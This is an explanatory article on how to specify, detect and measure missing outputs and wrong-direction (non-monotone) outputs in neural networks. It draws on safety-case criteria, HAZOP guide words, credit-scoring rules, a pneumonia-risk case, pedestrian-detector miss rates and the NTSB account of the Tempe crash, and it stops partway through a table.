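# Missing outputs and wrong-direction outputs in neural networks: how to specify, find, prove and prevent them

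## What missing outputs and reversed outputs are

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes mainly from numbers fitted to examples, not from rules written by a programmer. Neural networks find pedestrians in camera images, answer questions in text, score applicants for credit and regulate engines. Two of their failures are hard to rule out. In an omission failure, a network gives no output for an input it should handle, as when a car's camera system reports no cyclist although one is on the road. In a direction failure, the network's output moves the wrong way, as when a credit model lowers an applicant's estimated risk because the applicant has missed more payments.

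Ordinary accuracy figures tend not to show missing or reversed outputs. A missing output leaves nothing to inspect, and a reversed output can look reasonable until someone compares it with the output for a neighbouring input.

### How a network computes

A network takes in a list of numbers (pixel brightnesses, sensor readings, an applicant's income and debts) and passes them through a series of layers made up of units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. *Some Basic Principles of Neural Computation*, an introductory textbook chapter, describes excitatory connections, which tend to make the next neuron active, and inhibitory connections, which tend to make it dormant. These correspond to positive and negative weights. Negative weights allow a rising input to lower an output.

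The most common activation function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which turns a unit's sum z into max(0, z), replacing negative sums with 0 and leaving the rest unchanged. A network of these units is a continuous function made of linear pieces. If the network has a single input, its graph is a chain of straight segments, with corners where some unit switches on or off.

To set the weights, the training program starts from random values, runs the network on examples with known answers, measures the error, and shifts each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. The gradient gives this direction. According to Google's guidance for developers, a ReLU unit can get stuck once its weighted sum falls below 0. It then outputs 0, contributes nothing to the result, and no gradient flows through it to adjust its weights. After training, developers usually test the network on examples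 they held back, most often from the same source as the training examples.

Reading the code reveals little about missing or reversed outputs. *Taxonomy of Real DL Faults* (2019) points out that a network can depart from its expected behaviour even when the program that builds it has no bugs, for instance because someone chose the learning settings badly.

### The two definitions

Let X be the set of valid inputs, meaning those within the range of conditions the system must handle. Let f(x) be the network's output for input x.

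An omission failure is an input x in X for which the system should deliver an output but delivers no usable one. If the output has several required parts, such as one box around each pedestrian in a picture, x also counts when any of those parts is missing. A detector that reports only two of the three pedestrians in a picture has an omission failure on that picture.

A direction failure needs a stated requirement first. The requirement names one input, number i, and a sign s. The sign is +1 if the output must never fall as input i rises, and −1 if it must never rise. The failure is then a pair of valid inputs x and x′ that agree in everything except input i, with x′ the higher of the two in that input, such that

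s · (f(x′) − f(x)) < 0.

A level output is acceptable, since the inequality is strict.

A direction failure involves the outputs at two inputs, whereas an omission or an ordinary wrong answer occurs at a single input. Suppose the true values at two neighbouring inputs are 10 and 11, and the specification tolerates an error of 2 either way. Outputs of 11.5 and 9.5 are both within tolerance, but the output falls where it should rise. Conversely, a network whose output is always 50 units too high is wrong at every input but never changes in the wrong direction.

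Omission differs from several similar cases. A false alarm, which safety engineers call commission, is an output where none was due. A late answer has the right content but misses its deadline. If the receiving program has already continued without it, the late answer becomes an omission at that point in the system, so a requirement that an output must exist is of little use without a deadline. An abstention is an answer withheld by design, and it breaks a requirement only if the requirement did not allow it for that input. A missing output for an input outside X does not count as an omission failure.

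### Where an output can disappear

A plain layered network returns a number for every list of numbers it receives, barring numerical faults such as overflow. Even a stuck ReLU unit outputs 0, which is still a value. Most missing outputs therefore arise in the steps around the network.

One such step is the threshold. An object detector scores each candidate object and discards those below a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5, a pedestrian who scores 0.49 is left out of the output, even though the network had computed where the pedestrian stood. In a language model, the step is decoding. The network only scores the possible next pieces of text. A separate procedure picks one, appends it, and repeats until it picks a marker that ends the answer. If it picks that marker first, the answer is empty. The wrapper, the conventional software that prepares the input and passes on the result, can also cause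 a missing output. It may reject a picture as too dark, run into a time limit, or fail to read the format of the network's answer.

A developer who tests only f, and not the whole system, will hardly ever see an omission.

### A network that fits rising data and still falls

Take a system with one input x, valid from 0 to 6, and a requirement that the output must never fall as x rises. There are four training examples: at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3 the right answers are 0, 1, 2 and 3. Here is a network with two ReLU units:

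f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 3)

Up to x = 3, the second unit outputs 0, so f(x) = x and the network matches all four examples exactly. Above 3, both units are active, and f(x) = x − 2(x − 3) = 6 − x. So f(4) = 2, f(5) = 1 and f(6) = 0. The inputs 3 and 5 form a counterexample because f(5) = 1 is less than f(3) = 3.

More testing of the usual kind does not help. Ten thousand test points between 0 and 3 would all come out perfect. Nor does more training on the same data, and it is worth seeing exactly why. Replace the −2 by an unknown weight v:

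f(x) = ReLU(x) + v ReLU(x − 3)

The second unit outputs 0 at every training example, so v has no effect on the error. Its gradient is therefore zero, and training leaves it unchanged. The network gives f(5) = 5 with v = 0, 1 with v = −2, and −3 with v = −4, and all three versions fit the data equally well. The slope above 3 is 1 + v, so the network is monotone (never decreasing) exactly when v is at least −1, but the four examples don't determine whether v meets that condition. On the training data, the second unit is one of Google's stuck units, but in use it becomes active at the first input above 3.

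The same example can produce a missing output. Suppose the wrapper passes on a reading only if it is 1.5 or more, and a report is due whenever x is 2 or more. At x = 3 the reading is 3 and the report goes out. At x = 5, the more severe input, the reversal inside the network lowers the reading to 1, so the wrapper drops it and no report goes out.

One might object that the example cheats, because it leaves the range of the data. It does, but the requirement fixes the valid inputs and the data often cover only part of them. Gaps inside the range can do the same damage anyway. The network

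g(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1) + 4 ReLU(x − 1.5) − 2 ReLU(x − 2)

also passes through all four examples, yet g(1) = 1 and g(1.5) = 0.5. A denser test set would find this dip easily enough. With one input, density is cheap. With ten inputs, a grid of ten values for each already has ten billion points.

Noise differs because the fit itself causes the reversal. Suppose the instrument recorded 1 at x = 1 and 0.8 at x = 2, where the true value is 2. A network trained to zero error must reproduce both records, so its output falls between these two points when it should rise.

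Correlated inputs are harder to notice. Suppose two temperature sensors on the same turbine gave equal readings, t₁ and t₂, in every training record, and the output should equal the temperature and rise with either reading. The function 2t₁ − t₂ fits every record exactly, because it equals the temperature whenever the readings are equal. But if t₂ alone rises by 10 degrees, the output falls by 10. The training records don't determine the sign of each weight, because neither reading ever changes without the other.

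### Early work in safety engineering

Safety engineers first met a more general version of the problem, which was that nobody had a good way to write down what a network was supposed to do. Morgan and Austin (1995), in *Safety critical neural networks*, complained of a lack of "rigid" specification methods, meaning methods not open to misinterpretation. They remarked that it was tempting to believe that proof of conformance would be relatively easy with such a method. That looks optimistic for direction requirements. Each is a single inequality, about as rigid as a specification gets, but proving that a sizeable network satisfies it still takes a good deal of computation.

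In 2003 Kurd and Kelly, in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, began from the fact that networks in safety-related work held at most advisory roles, because nobody had produced a convincing safety argument for them. They set out what a safety case, the reasoned and evidenced argument that a system is acceptably safe, would have to establish. The top goal, G1, is that the network is acceptably safe to perform a specified function in its context. Four criteria support it:

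- G2: the network maps inputs to outputs correctly, either for the whole target function or for a subset whose hazards the engineers have identified and dealt with.
- G3: its observable behaviour is predictable and repeatable, so that further learning does not spoil a mapping that was valid before.
- G4: it tolerates faulty inputs, meaning inputs outside the specified set, by suppressing them or by staying in a safe state.
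- G5: it creates no hazardous outputs, whatever the quality of the input. Output monitors and bounds are among the suggested means.

A direction failure belongs under G2 because it is a fault in the mapping. The bounds suggested for G5 would not catch it, since a monitor that accepts any output from 0 to 3 would accept f(5) = 1. Kurd and Kelly also held that black-box methods, which infer the function from outputs alone, could not satisfy G2, and they asked for analysis of the individual neurons and weights. The running example partly supports them, because no test input between 0 and 3 exposes the fault, while anyone who looks at the weight −2 can work it out in a minute. In a network with millions of weights, there is no single weight that would show the fault this way. They also listed noise during training and the need to represent the desired function with a limited number of samples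 as typical problems of networks, and both are among the causes worked through above.

The York group later attached failure modes to each criterion. They list a missing output under G4 and G5, along with an output outside a safe region, and they list a response that comes too late separately. The closest entry to a direction failure is under G2, an output that is discontinuous (jumps) over a series of inputs, but this is a different fault. The function f above is continuous and its slope is never steeper than 1 in either direction, so it would pass any check for jumps.

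The group also built a network to meet the criteria, called the Safety Critical Artificial Neural Network (SCANN). *Using fuzzy self-organising maps for safety critical systems* (Kurd and Kelly, 2007) describes how they took an existing design that combines a network with fuzzy rules (if–then rules whose conditions can hold to a degree) and added constraints derived from hazard analysis. Engineers can read the rules, so they can argue directly from them that the design mitigates particular failure modes, and the network can keep learning within the constraints. *Using Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks in Gas Turbine Aero-Engine Control* (Kurd and Kelly, 2005) describes an earlier trial on a simulated jet engine, where the controller could adapt as the engine degraded.

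*Establishing a Framework for Dynamic Risk Management in 'Intelligent' Aero-Engine Control*, by Kurd, Kelly and colleagues, names "omission" and "commission" of output as failure modes that apply to every function a controller might perform, and points back to SCANN's design features as a way to address them. It does not list a reversed output. It does discuss discontinuity, extreme outputs and derivatives, but the concern about derivatives is speed, for example an engine nozzle that opens too fast, and a limit on how fast an output changes does not constrain whether it rises or falls. The paper states directions as facts about the engine (more fuel flow gives more thrust, and a faster high-pressure compressor gives hotter turbine blades) but does not turn them into requirements on the controller. Doing so would probably not have been a large step, and SCANN's constraints look like a natural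 place for such requirements.

Kurd and colleagues acknowledged that safety engineers find it impractical to work out the bounds for controllers with several inputs, and that the bounds stay fixed when conditions change. In their example, normal flight calls for a surge margin (the distance the engine keeps from a dangerous instability of its airflow) of 6.6% and a turbine blade temperature of 813 °C. When the pilot needs thrust to avoid a collision, almost regardless of the risk to the engine, the figures become 1% and 1,730 °C. A network held to the first set of bounds would be useless in that emergency, even though it met its safety specification.

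For a long time, later assessments were no more optimistic. Hessami and Sutherland (2019), in *Potential Methods to Enhance Safety within Neural Network Based Systems*, reported that engineers considered it impossible, with the methods of the time, to prove such systems acceptably safe in uses like autonomous vehicles and process control. Brown (2025), in *Safe Integration of Machine Learning in Aircraft Platforms*, still expected regulatory approval in aviation to be a formidable task, and Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), published by Britain's nuclear regulator, lists data-driven behaviour and unexpected behaviour among the challenges of assurance. But there are now procedures to follow. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025), from the British standards body BSI, applies a specification for AI in road vehicles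 to one function, object detection, from the start of the safety lifecycle to an assurance argument.

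## Deciding which outputs are due and which way they must move

Some missing outputs do no harm. In *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, Molloy and McDermid (2022) show a street scene in which a detector missed three partly hidden pedestrians. They say the car's behaviour was arguably still safe, because the detector had found the pedestrian most exposed to the car. Engineers therefore start from hazards when they set requirements. They usually do this with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which they go through a system's outputs and ask what would happen if each one went wrong.

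### Guide words

The chemical industry developed HAZOP for pipework. A team of specialists takes a flow, such as coolant in a pipe, and combines it with each guide word in a fixed list, which gives no flow, more flow, less flow and reverse flow. For each combination that could occur, the team records causes, consequences and remedies. In the classical list, "no" means the complete negation of the design intent, which in a pipe is an omission failure, and "reverse" means its logical opposite, which in a pipe is a direction failure.

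Molloy and McDermid adapted the words to learned perception. "No" came to mean failing to identify a relevant element of the scene, and "late" came to mean identifying it too late for safe behaviour. They added "intermittent" for an object the system finds, loses and finds again. One of their examples is the crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg. The software kept changing its classification of her, discarded her track each time, and registered her as a hazard in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact.

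"Reverse" became a change of sign, such as reporting that a pedestrian walking towards the car is walking away from it. In their table for automated lane centring, a reversed lane curvature makes the car steer the wrong way through a bend. A reversed distance to the vehicle ahead is physically impossible, so a simple check can reject it. They still want that check written down as a requirement, because a medical device that ignored impossible values had contributed to two deaths.

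A change of sign shows at a single input, so it is not quite a direction failure, which shows only across inputs. For example, a detector's confidence might drop as a pedestrian comes nearer but stay positive throughout, so its sign is never wrong. The team will find this failure only if it applies "reverse" to the response, meaning how the confidence changes as the distance shrinks.

*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues, 2022) presents HILLS, a method that applies guide words such as "no" at three levels: the whole system, the process of developing the network, and the inside of the network. The test case is an underwater robot that finds its dock by camera. At the system level, "no action" covers a brief loss of camera data, after which the current pushes the robot off course. At a lower level, "no localisation" means that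 the robot loses its estimate of its own position. Because both entries contain "no", the analysts check whether one causes the other. This check suits omission failures well because an output can disappear at many steps.

HILLS is less helpful for finding direction failures. Its new guide words are "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "perturbed" and "incapable" (for data that nobody can label), and "wrong" is the closest to a reversal. *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (Chambers, 2025), a proposal from a scientist at Britain's Health and Safety Executive, adds "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift". In its worked example, one omission is a factory vehicle's failure to detect dark objects because its training data had too little variety. Here too, no guide word prompts the team to look for a reversal. A team that uses either list should probably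 keep the old "reverse" alongside it.

Here is a small table for a pedestrian detector. The figures are invented.

| Guide word | Deviation | Consequence | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No box around a pedestrian in the car's path | The car does not brake | A box for every pedestrian at least 40 pixels tall |
| Part of | Two boxes for a group of three | The car avoids two people and hits the third | One box per person, including people half hidden by others |
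| Late | The box arrives after the car has chosen its path | The car brakes too late | A box within 0.1 seconds of the picture |
| Intermittent | The box comes and goes | The car loses track of where the person is heading | No gap longer than two pictures |
| Reverse | Confidence falls as the pedestrian gets nearer | The score drops below the cut-off when the danger is greatest | Confidence never falls as the distance shrinks from 50 m to 5 m |

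The last column is still incomplete. To complete it, the engineer describes the valid inputs, defines what counts as an output, states when the system may abstain, lists the inputs that must move the output in a particular direction, and sets the range and tolerance for each direction.

### Valid inputs, outputs and abstentions

Developers need to describe the valid inputs twice, once for the system and once for the network. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls the first description the operational domain and the second the operational design domain (ODD) of the AI component, whereas the car industry uses "ODD" for the system-level description. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) quotes EASA's objective that developers define the ODD's parameters and trace them to those of the operational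 domain. For the pedestrian detector, the system-level condition might be "daylight, no heavy rain". The network needs more specific conditions, such as a minimum light level and a range of pedestrian heights in pixels. Werner and colleagues also want the distribution of each parameter, because developers use the same description to check whether the training data are complete.

Without such a description, the examples are the only specification. The National Academies, in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), point out that this specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect data for every combination of inputs. Safety then depends on the assumption that the network behaves smoothly between its examples. The network g in the previous section violates that assumption because it dips between two training points.

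The engineer next has to specify the output. For a detector, this means saying how closely a box must fit, when it must arrive and which objects need one. The requirement could exempt pedestrians who are less exposed than someone the detector has already found, but that requires a definition of "exposed", and exposure is much harder to check than height in pixels. For a detector that outputs a number, the engineer also has to say what quantity the number estimates. The pneumonia case below depends on that choice.

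An abstention should be a separate message, such as "camera blocked", so that the receiving program can distinguish it from an empty road. Abstention also needs a limit, because a detector that always abstains never misses a pedestrian without warning but is useless (the next section covers the drawbacks of rejecting inputs). The condition for abstaining needs a source of information that works when the network fails. The National Academies describe a driving system that may operate only on freeways, by day and in good weather. Satellite positioning can identify the road, but if the system relies on learned vision to recognise fog, it will sometimes miss the fog. Detecting unfamiliar objects is no more dependable, because a network learns only the features that its training task needed. A requirement that allows abstention "when the picture is unclear" therefore makes the exemption depend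 on the network it is meant to constrain. Conditions based on a light meter and a list of permitted roads are cruder, but an engineer can check them.

### Directions, ranges and tolerances

For a credit model, "no" leads to one requirement, that every complete application gets a risk estimate or an explicit referral to a human. Most of the other requirements come from "reverse". In this second invented table, the output is the estimated risk of default.

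| Input | Requirement on estimated risk, all other inputs equal | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments in two years | Never falls as the number rises | 0 to 24 |
| Total debt | Never falls as debt rises | $0 to $200,000 |
| Yearly income | Never rises as income rises | $10,000 to $250,000 |
| Age | No higher at 62 or over than at any younger age | 18 to 100 |
| Number of credit accounts | None | – |

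The last row deliberately sets no direction, because risk could reasonably fall and then rise with the number of accounts. Somebody with no accounts has no record to judge, and somebody with fifteen may have borrowed too much. The model is therefore partially monotone, meaning that its output must move in a set direction for some named inputs and may move either way for the others. Requiring a direction for every input can force a model to be wrong. For example, very low and very high body temperatures are both dangerous in a sick patient. A model whose estimated risk can never fall as temperature rises cannot rate the coldest patients as higher risk than patients with a normal temperature.

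The age row comes from Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act. It lets a lender use age in a statistically sound scoring system, but the lender may not give an elderly applicant's age (62 or older) a negative factor or value. A value is negative if it is less favourable than the lender's experience warrants or than the value for the most favoured younger age group. Suppose a scorecard on which more points are better gives 10 points for ages under 30, 25 for 30 to 49, and 20 for 50 to 61. Applicants aged 62 or older must get at least 25, and more if the lender's experience warrants it.

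This rule is easy to mistranslate into a required direction. Checking only that the score does not drop between 61 and 62 would allow 20 points for the elderly, which the rule forbids. Requiring that the score never fall with age would keep the elderly from getting fewer points for age than younger groups, but it would also prohibit the drop at 50, which the elderly-applicant rule allows. The accurate version requires every age from 62 up to get at least as many points as every age below 62. In a network, age has no fixed number of points because its effect can depend on the other inputs, so the natural translation is to compare the scores separately for each combination of those inputs.

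The condition "all other inputs equal" can also cause trouble, because some inputs may never change separately. The previous section described two temperature sensors on one turbine and the function 2t₁ − t₂, which falls when t₂ rises alone. If the sensors always agree, no valid pair of inputs has t₂ rising alone, so the function breaks no requirement. It does break one if a sensor can drift, since such pairs are then valid. The engineer has to decide which inputs can move separately, and may need a second requirement for inputs that move together.

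A range keeps a requirement away from places where it stops being true. The detector's rule ends at 5 m because a person closer than that may no longer fit in the picture. A tolerance, τ, allows for small irregularities:

s · (f(x′) − f(x)) ≥ −τ

As before, s is the required sign and x′ is the higher input. The tolerance must apply to every pair in the range, not just to neighbours. If a tolerance of 0.5 percentage points applied only to neighbours, a credit model could lower the estimated risk by 0.4 points for each missed payment. An applicant's estimated risk would then be 4.8 points lower with twelve missed payments than with none, even though each step was within the tolerance.

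The remaining choice is whether the requirement is global, covering every pair of valid inputs, or local, covering only inputs near a given point, such as one applicant's record with the income changed by up to 10%. The network f in the previous section rises everywhere within 1 of the input x = 1, so it meets a local requirement there, although it falls between 3 and 6. Local requirements are easier to check and can be enough to support a single decision, but meeting one at a thousand records doesn't prove that the network meets it at the records in between.

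A global requirement is easy to write for a credit model because the valid inputs are ranges of numbers. It is usually hard to write for a camera, since, as the National Academies note, nobody has a clear way to specify in terms of pixels that a picture contains a car. Engineers can still take a particular picture and specify how the output must behave as one controlled quantity, such as brightness, changes. For perception, a local requirement like this is often the most that anyone can state exactly.

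### Asthma and pneumonia

In *An Evaluation of Machine-Learning Methods for Predicting Pneumonia Mortality* (1997), Cooper and colleagues used the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients to compare ways of predicting which patients would die. They wanted to help doctors admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk patients at home. Caruana and colleagues later reported in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that one program in the project, which learned readable rules, had produced the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

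The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate below that of other patients. Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. On one dataset, a network ranked a random patient who died as higher risk than a random survivor 86% of the time, against 77% for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. The researchers still judged the networks too risky to use on patients. They could have corrected for asthma, but they couldn't see what other patterns of this kind a network had learned. In 2015 Caruana and colleagues trained a model that adds up a separate, visible effect for each input, plus effects for some pairs of inputs. It also learned the asthma pattern, but an expert could see the pattern and delete or redraw it.

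Did the models make a mistake? Some invented numbers help here. Suppose that under ordinary care 10% of patients without asthma die and 20% of those with it, and that intensive care cuts these figures to 4% and 8%. Asthma doubles the risk under either kind of care. Now suppose that doctors give intensive care to 95% of asthmatic patients and 10% of the others. The death rates in the records are

with asthma: 0.95 × 8% + 0.05 × 20% = 8.6%

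without asthma: 0.10 × 4% + 0.90 × 10% = 9.4%

A model that predicts 8.6% and 9.4% is correct. Testing it on new patients from the same hospitals would reveal no error, because about 8.6% of those with asthma would die, as predicted. So the second reading, that the model correctly predicted outcomes under existing treatment, describes the model better. *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) includes a category for outputs that are accurate but still hazardous, such as a lane-keeping system's correct measurement of its distance to lane markings that are no longer in force.

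The system is still at fault under the second reading. It was meant to help decide who could safely go without hospital care, so doctors need to know the risk under the care a patient would get if the model classified the case as low-risk. In the example that risk is 20%, but the model outputs 8.6%. Acting on the prediction also makes it false, because doctors withdraw the treatment that kept the risk low. The fault is in defining the output as "risk of death" without specifying the treatment.

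A direction requirement alone would not have repaired this. Suppose a model whose only input is asthma is fitted to the same records, with the requirement that asthma never lower the estimate. If one patient in ten has asthma, the best fit gives everybody 9.3%. This removes the reversal, but the estimate for asthmatic patients is still less than half of their 20% death rate under ordinary care. Adding the treatment as an input is better, but there is little data to support it. Of 1,000 asthmatic patients, only 50 had ordinary care, and about 10 of those died. If doctors chose the mildest cases for ordinary care, even that death rate is too low for the rest. The direction requirement is still worth writing once the engineer has defined the output, because a model that breaks it alerts people to look at the data.

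### What standards ask for in late 2026

For cars, the main document is ISO/PAS 8800, the specification that BSI's object-detection use case applies. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024) covers the risk from "output insufficiencies" of AI elements, systematic errors and random hardware errors. Missing and reversed outputs both count as output insufficiencies. The specification describes properties that developers can use in a safety argument, but according to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) it does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks. ISO published it in December 2024 and has listed it as due for revision since February 2026.

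ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers safety functions across industries. It is a technical report, so developers are not bound by it. India adopted its text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I can follow existing safety standards, Class II needs additional methods to show the required properties, and Class III has no known adequate methods. Deep learning models are more likely to fall in Class II or III. If engineers can state exactly which way an output must move and check that it does, this helps somewhat in arguing for Class II. It is much harder to turn "there is a pedestrian here" into a property that engineers can state exactly and check.

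The report's successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, will have separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. ISO/IEC proposed the series with no change of scope. The comment period for the committee draft of Part 3, the examples, closed in April 2026.

In aviation, EASA sets objectives, such as the one on tracing parameters, but as Werner and colleagues complain, it does not specify tools or processes for meeting them. EASA has proposed a third issue of its concept paper, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and symbolic AI. A separate proposal, NPA 2025-07, sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Both were still proposals when EASA (2026) presented them to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September. That month, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan,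 2026) reported that the agency was moving toward requirements for specific domains.

The industry standard meant to supply a process, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is late. Its publishers, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), were aiming for June 2026. The responsible working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists 31 December 2026 for ED-324, which is still a draft, and mid-2027 for the supporting information and use cases. In the talk *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, Kirov, an engineer at Collins Aerospace, expects formal methods (mathematical proof about the software) to play a large role in getting machine learning on board aircraft. Collins has already tried them on a neural network in a joint project with EASA.

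## Measuring missed detections and rejected images

The pedestrian detector in the previous section had to put a box around every pedestrian at least 40 pixels tall. To test it, engineers have to count the pedestrians who got no box. This is difficult because the detector's output contains nothing about the people it missed, and because the system can miss a person at several points between the camera and the brakes.

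### From a picture to a tracked object

A detector begins by proposing candidate boxes, which mark places where an object might be. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors, including two-stage and one-stage designs. Two-stage detectors propose regions and then classify what is in them, while one-stage detectors do everything in a single pass, which is faster but less accurate. In both designs, a person who gets no candidate box will be missed, because the next two steps only discard boxes. Small figures are most at risk. If the software shrinks a picture from 1,920 pixels wide to 640 before passing it to the network, a pedestrian 40 pixels tall becomes 13 pixels tall, which may be too small for the network to propose a box.

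Each candidate gets a confidence score, and the software discards candidates that score below the cut-off, such as the pedestrian in the first section, who scored 0.49. The score isn't necessarily the probability that the candidate is correct, so passing a cut-off of 0.5 doesn't mean a candidate is more likely than not to be correct. *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger, 2020) notes that modern networks tend to be overconfident and sometimes give wrong predictions high scores.

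The network usually proposes several boxes around the same person, so a step called non-maximum suppression keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes any other box that overlaps it too much. Engineers measure overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose one person is partly hidden behind another. Each correct box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and one lies 10 pixels to the right of the other. They share 30 × 100 = 3,000 square pixels and together cover 50 × 100 = 5,000, so their IoU is 0.6. If the software deletes boxes with an IoU above 0.5, it deletes the lower-scoring person's box, even if that box scored 0.9. A limit of 0.7 would keep both boxes but leave more duplicates elsewhere.

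Finally, a tracker links the boxes from successive pictures so that the car can estimate where each object is heading. Many trackers report a new object only after it has been detected in several pictures, to keep brief false alarms from making the car brake. Suppose the tracker needs detections in three pictures in a row, and the camera takes ten pictures a second. If the detector finds a person in 90% of pictures, independently each time, the tracker reports the person after just under four pictures on average. If the detector finds the person in only half of them, the average rises to 14 pictures, or 1.4 seconds. Trackers also drop an object after a few pictures without a box, and the wait then starts again.

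The program that plans the car's path cannot detect any of this because, as Molloy and McDermid point out, it has nothing to check the resulting model of the surroundings against and has to treat it as true. If a pedestrian is missing from that model, the program treats the space as free road. If the network misses an object in only one picture, a tracker can still fill the gap and keep what Sämann and colleagues call an error of the network from becoming a failure of the whole vehicle. People can also cause misses deliberately, for example by putting stickers on objects or on the camera lens.

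### Misses and false alarms

To measure misses, people first draw a box around every pedestrian in a set of test pictures. A pedestrian counts as found if one of the detector's boxes has an IoU above 50% with the hand-drawn box, which is the usual rule and the one that Li and colleagues used. Let TP be the number of pedestrians found (true positives), FN the number missed (false negatives) and FP the number of boxes that match no pedestrian (false positives). Then

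recall = TP / (TP + FN)

miss rate = 1 − recall = FN / (TP + FN)

false alarms per image = FP / number of images

A miss rate means little without the matching false-alarm rate, because lowering the detector's confidence cut-off reduces misses but usually adds false alarms. Suppose 1,000 images contain 2,000 pedestrians. With a cut-off of 0.5, the detector finds 1,800 of them and draws 100 false boxes, so its miss rate is 10% at 0.1 false alarms per image. With a cut-off of 0.3, it finds 1,900 and draws 1,000 false boxes, so its miss rate is 5% at 1 false alarm per image. At ten images a second, even the 0.5 cut-off produces an average of one false alarm per second, which is too many for a car to brake for each one.

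Counting FN requires labels made independently of the detector. To save time, labellers sometimes start from the detector's boxes and correct them. Suppose there are 100 pedestrians, the detector finds 90, and the labellers notice only four of the other ten. The records then contain 94 pedestrians, including four the detector missed, so the measured miss rate is 4.3% when the true rate is 10%.

A second detector can substitute for labels only if its misses are unrelated to those of the first. Say the second one finds 80 of the 100 people. If the misses are unrelated, the first detector finds about 72 of those 80, which gives the correct miss rate of 10%. But if both detectors tend to miss people in dark clothes, the first may find 78 of the 80, which makes its miss rate appear to be 2.5%. Statistical methods that guarantee an upper limit on the miss rate also need independent labels.

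### Ten pictures of the same person

A car takes many pictures of a pedestrian before it reaches them, so a miss rate of 10% per picture might seem harmless. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the person in ten pictures running is

0.1¹⁰ = 0.0000000001

or one in ten billion. If the misses are fully correlated, so that the detector either finds a person in every picture or in none, the chance is 10%. The miss rate per picture is the same in both cases.

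Real detectors fall somewhere in between, but a little correlation is enough to ruin the first figure. Suppose 5% of pedestrians are hard to detect, perhaps because of a dark coat against a dark hedge, and the detector misses them in 90% of pictures. It misses everyone else in about 5.8% of pictures, which keeps the overall rate at 10%. The chance of missing a random pedestrian ten times running is then almost entirely due to the hard cases:

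0.05 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.017

That is about one pedestrian in 57. Ten pictures taken within one second show the same person in the same clothes and surroundings, so there is little reason to expect misses to be independent. Testers therefore need to count missed people as well as missed boxes, which requires video in which each person keeps the same label throughout.

### Measured misses

Li and colleagues ran their eight detectors on 8,311 street images from four datasets. Two people independently labelled the pedestrians as adults or children, and a third settled disagreements. They labelled only pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall and barely obscured, so the results leave out the hardest cases.

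On average, the detectors missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults. All eight missed children more often, and the difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. The most accurate detectors had the largest relative gap. Faster RCNN, a widely used two-stage design, missed 26.1% of children and 5.2% of adults. At night the averages rose to 63.2% for children and 37.7% for adults. Differences by skin tone were small on average. Differences by gender were also small on average in daylight, but at night most detectors missed significantly more women than men.

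An overall miss rate would have hidden the problem with children. The pictures contained 19,524 labelled adults and only 591 children, so the overall rate is about 24.3%, barely above the rate for adults. Li and colleagues suggest that detectors miss children because children take up fewer pixels, and they found that children and undetected pedestrians both tend to have small bounding boxes. That is plausible, but detectors might also miss children because the training pictures contain few of them. Comparing children with adults of the same height in pixels would help to separate the two explanations.

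The absolute figures need more caution. The study doesn't report false alarms, because the unlabelled small and half-hidden pedestrians would have made them hard to count. A detector with a high miss rate may therefore just have had a stricter cut-off. This matters less for the gap between children and adults, since each detector used the same settings for both groups. The detectors are also several years old, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about cars on the road in 2026.

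Google's retinal software, which is already in use, looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, evaluated it on a random sample of 4,537 patients from a population of more than 600,000. It recognised 97.0% of cases that were severe or worse, a miss rate of 3%. The researchers also report a "clinically important" miss rate of 0%, which doesn't count the missed cases because the software had graded all of them as moderate disease. The 97.0% was calculated only from the patients with severe or worse disease, who were a fraction of the sample.

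### The crash in Tempe

It was also unclear how to count a miss in the Uber crash mentioned in the previous section. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and reconstructed the final seconds from the car's data. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a modified Volvo with an operator in the driver's seat was travelling at about 44 mph on the evening of 18 March 2018. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk.

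| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
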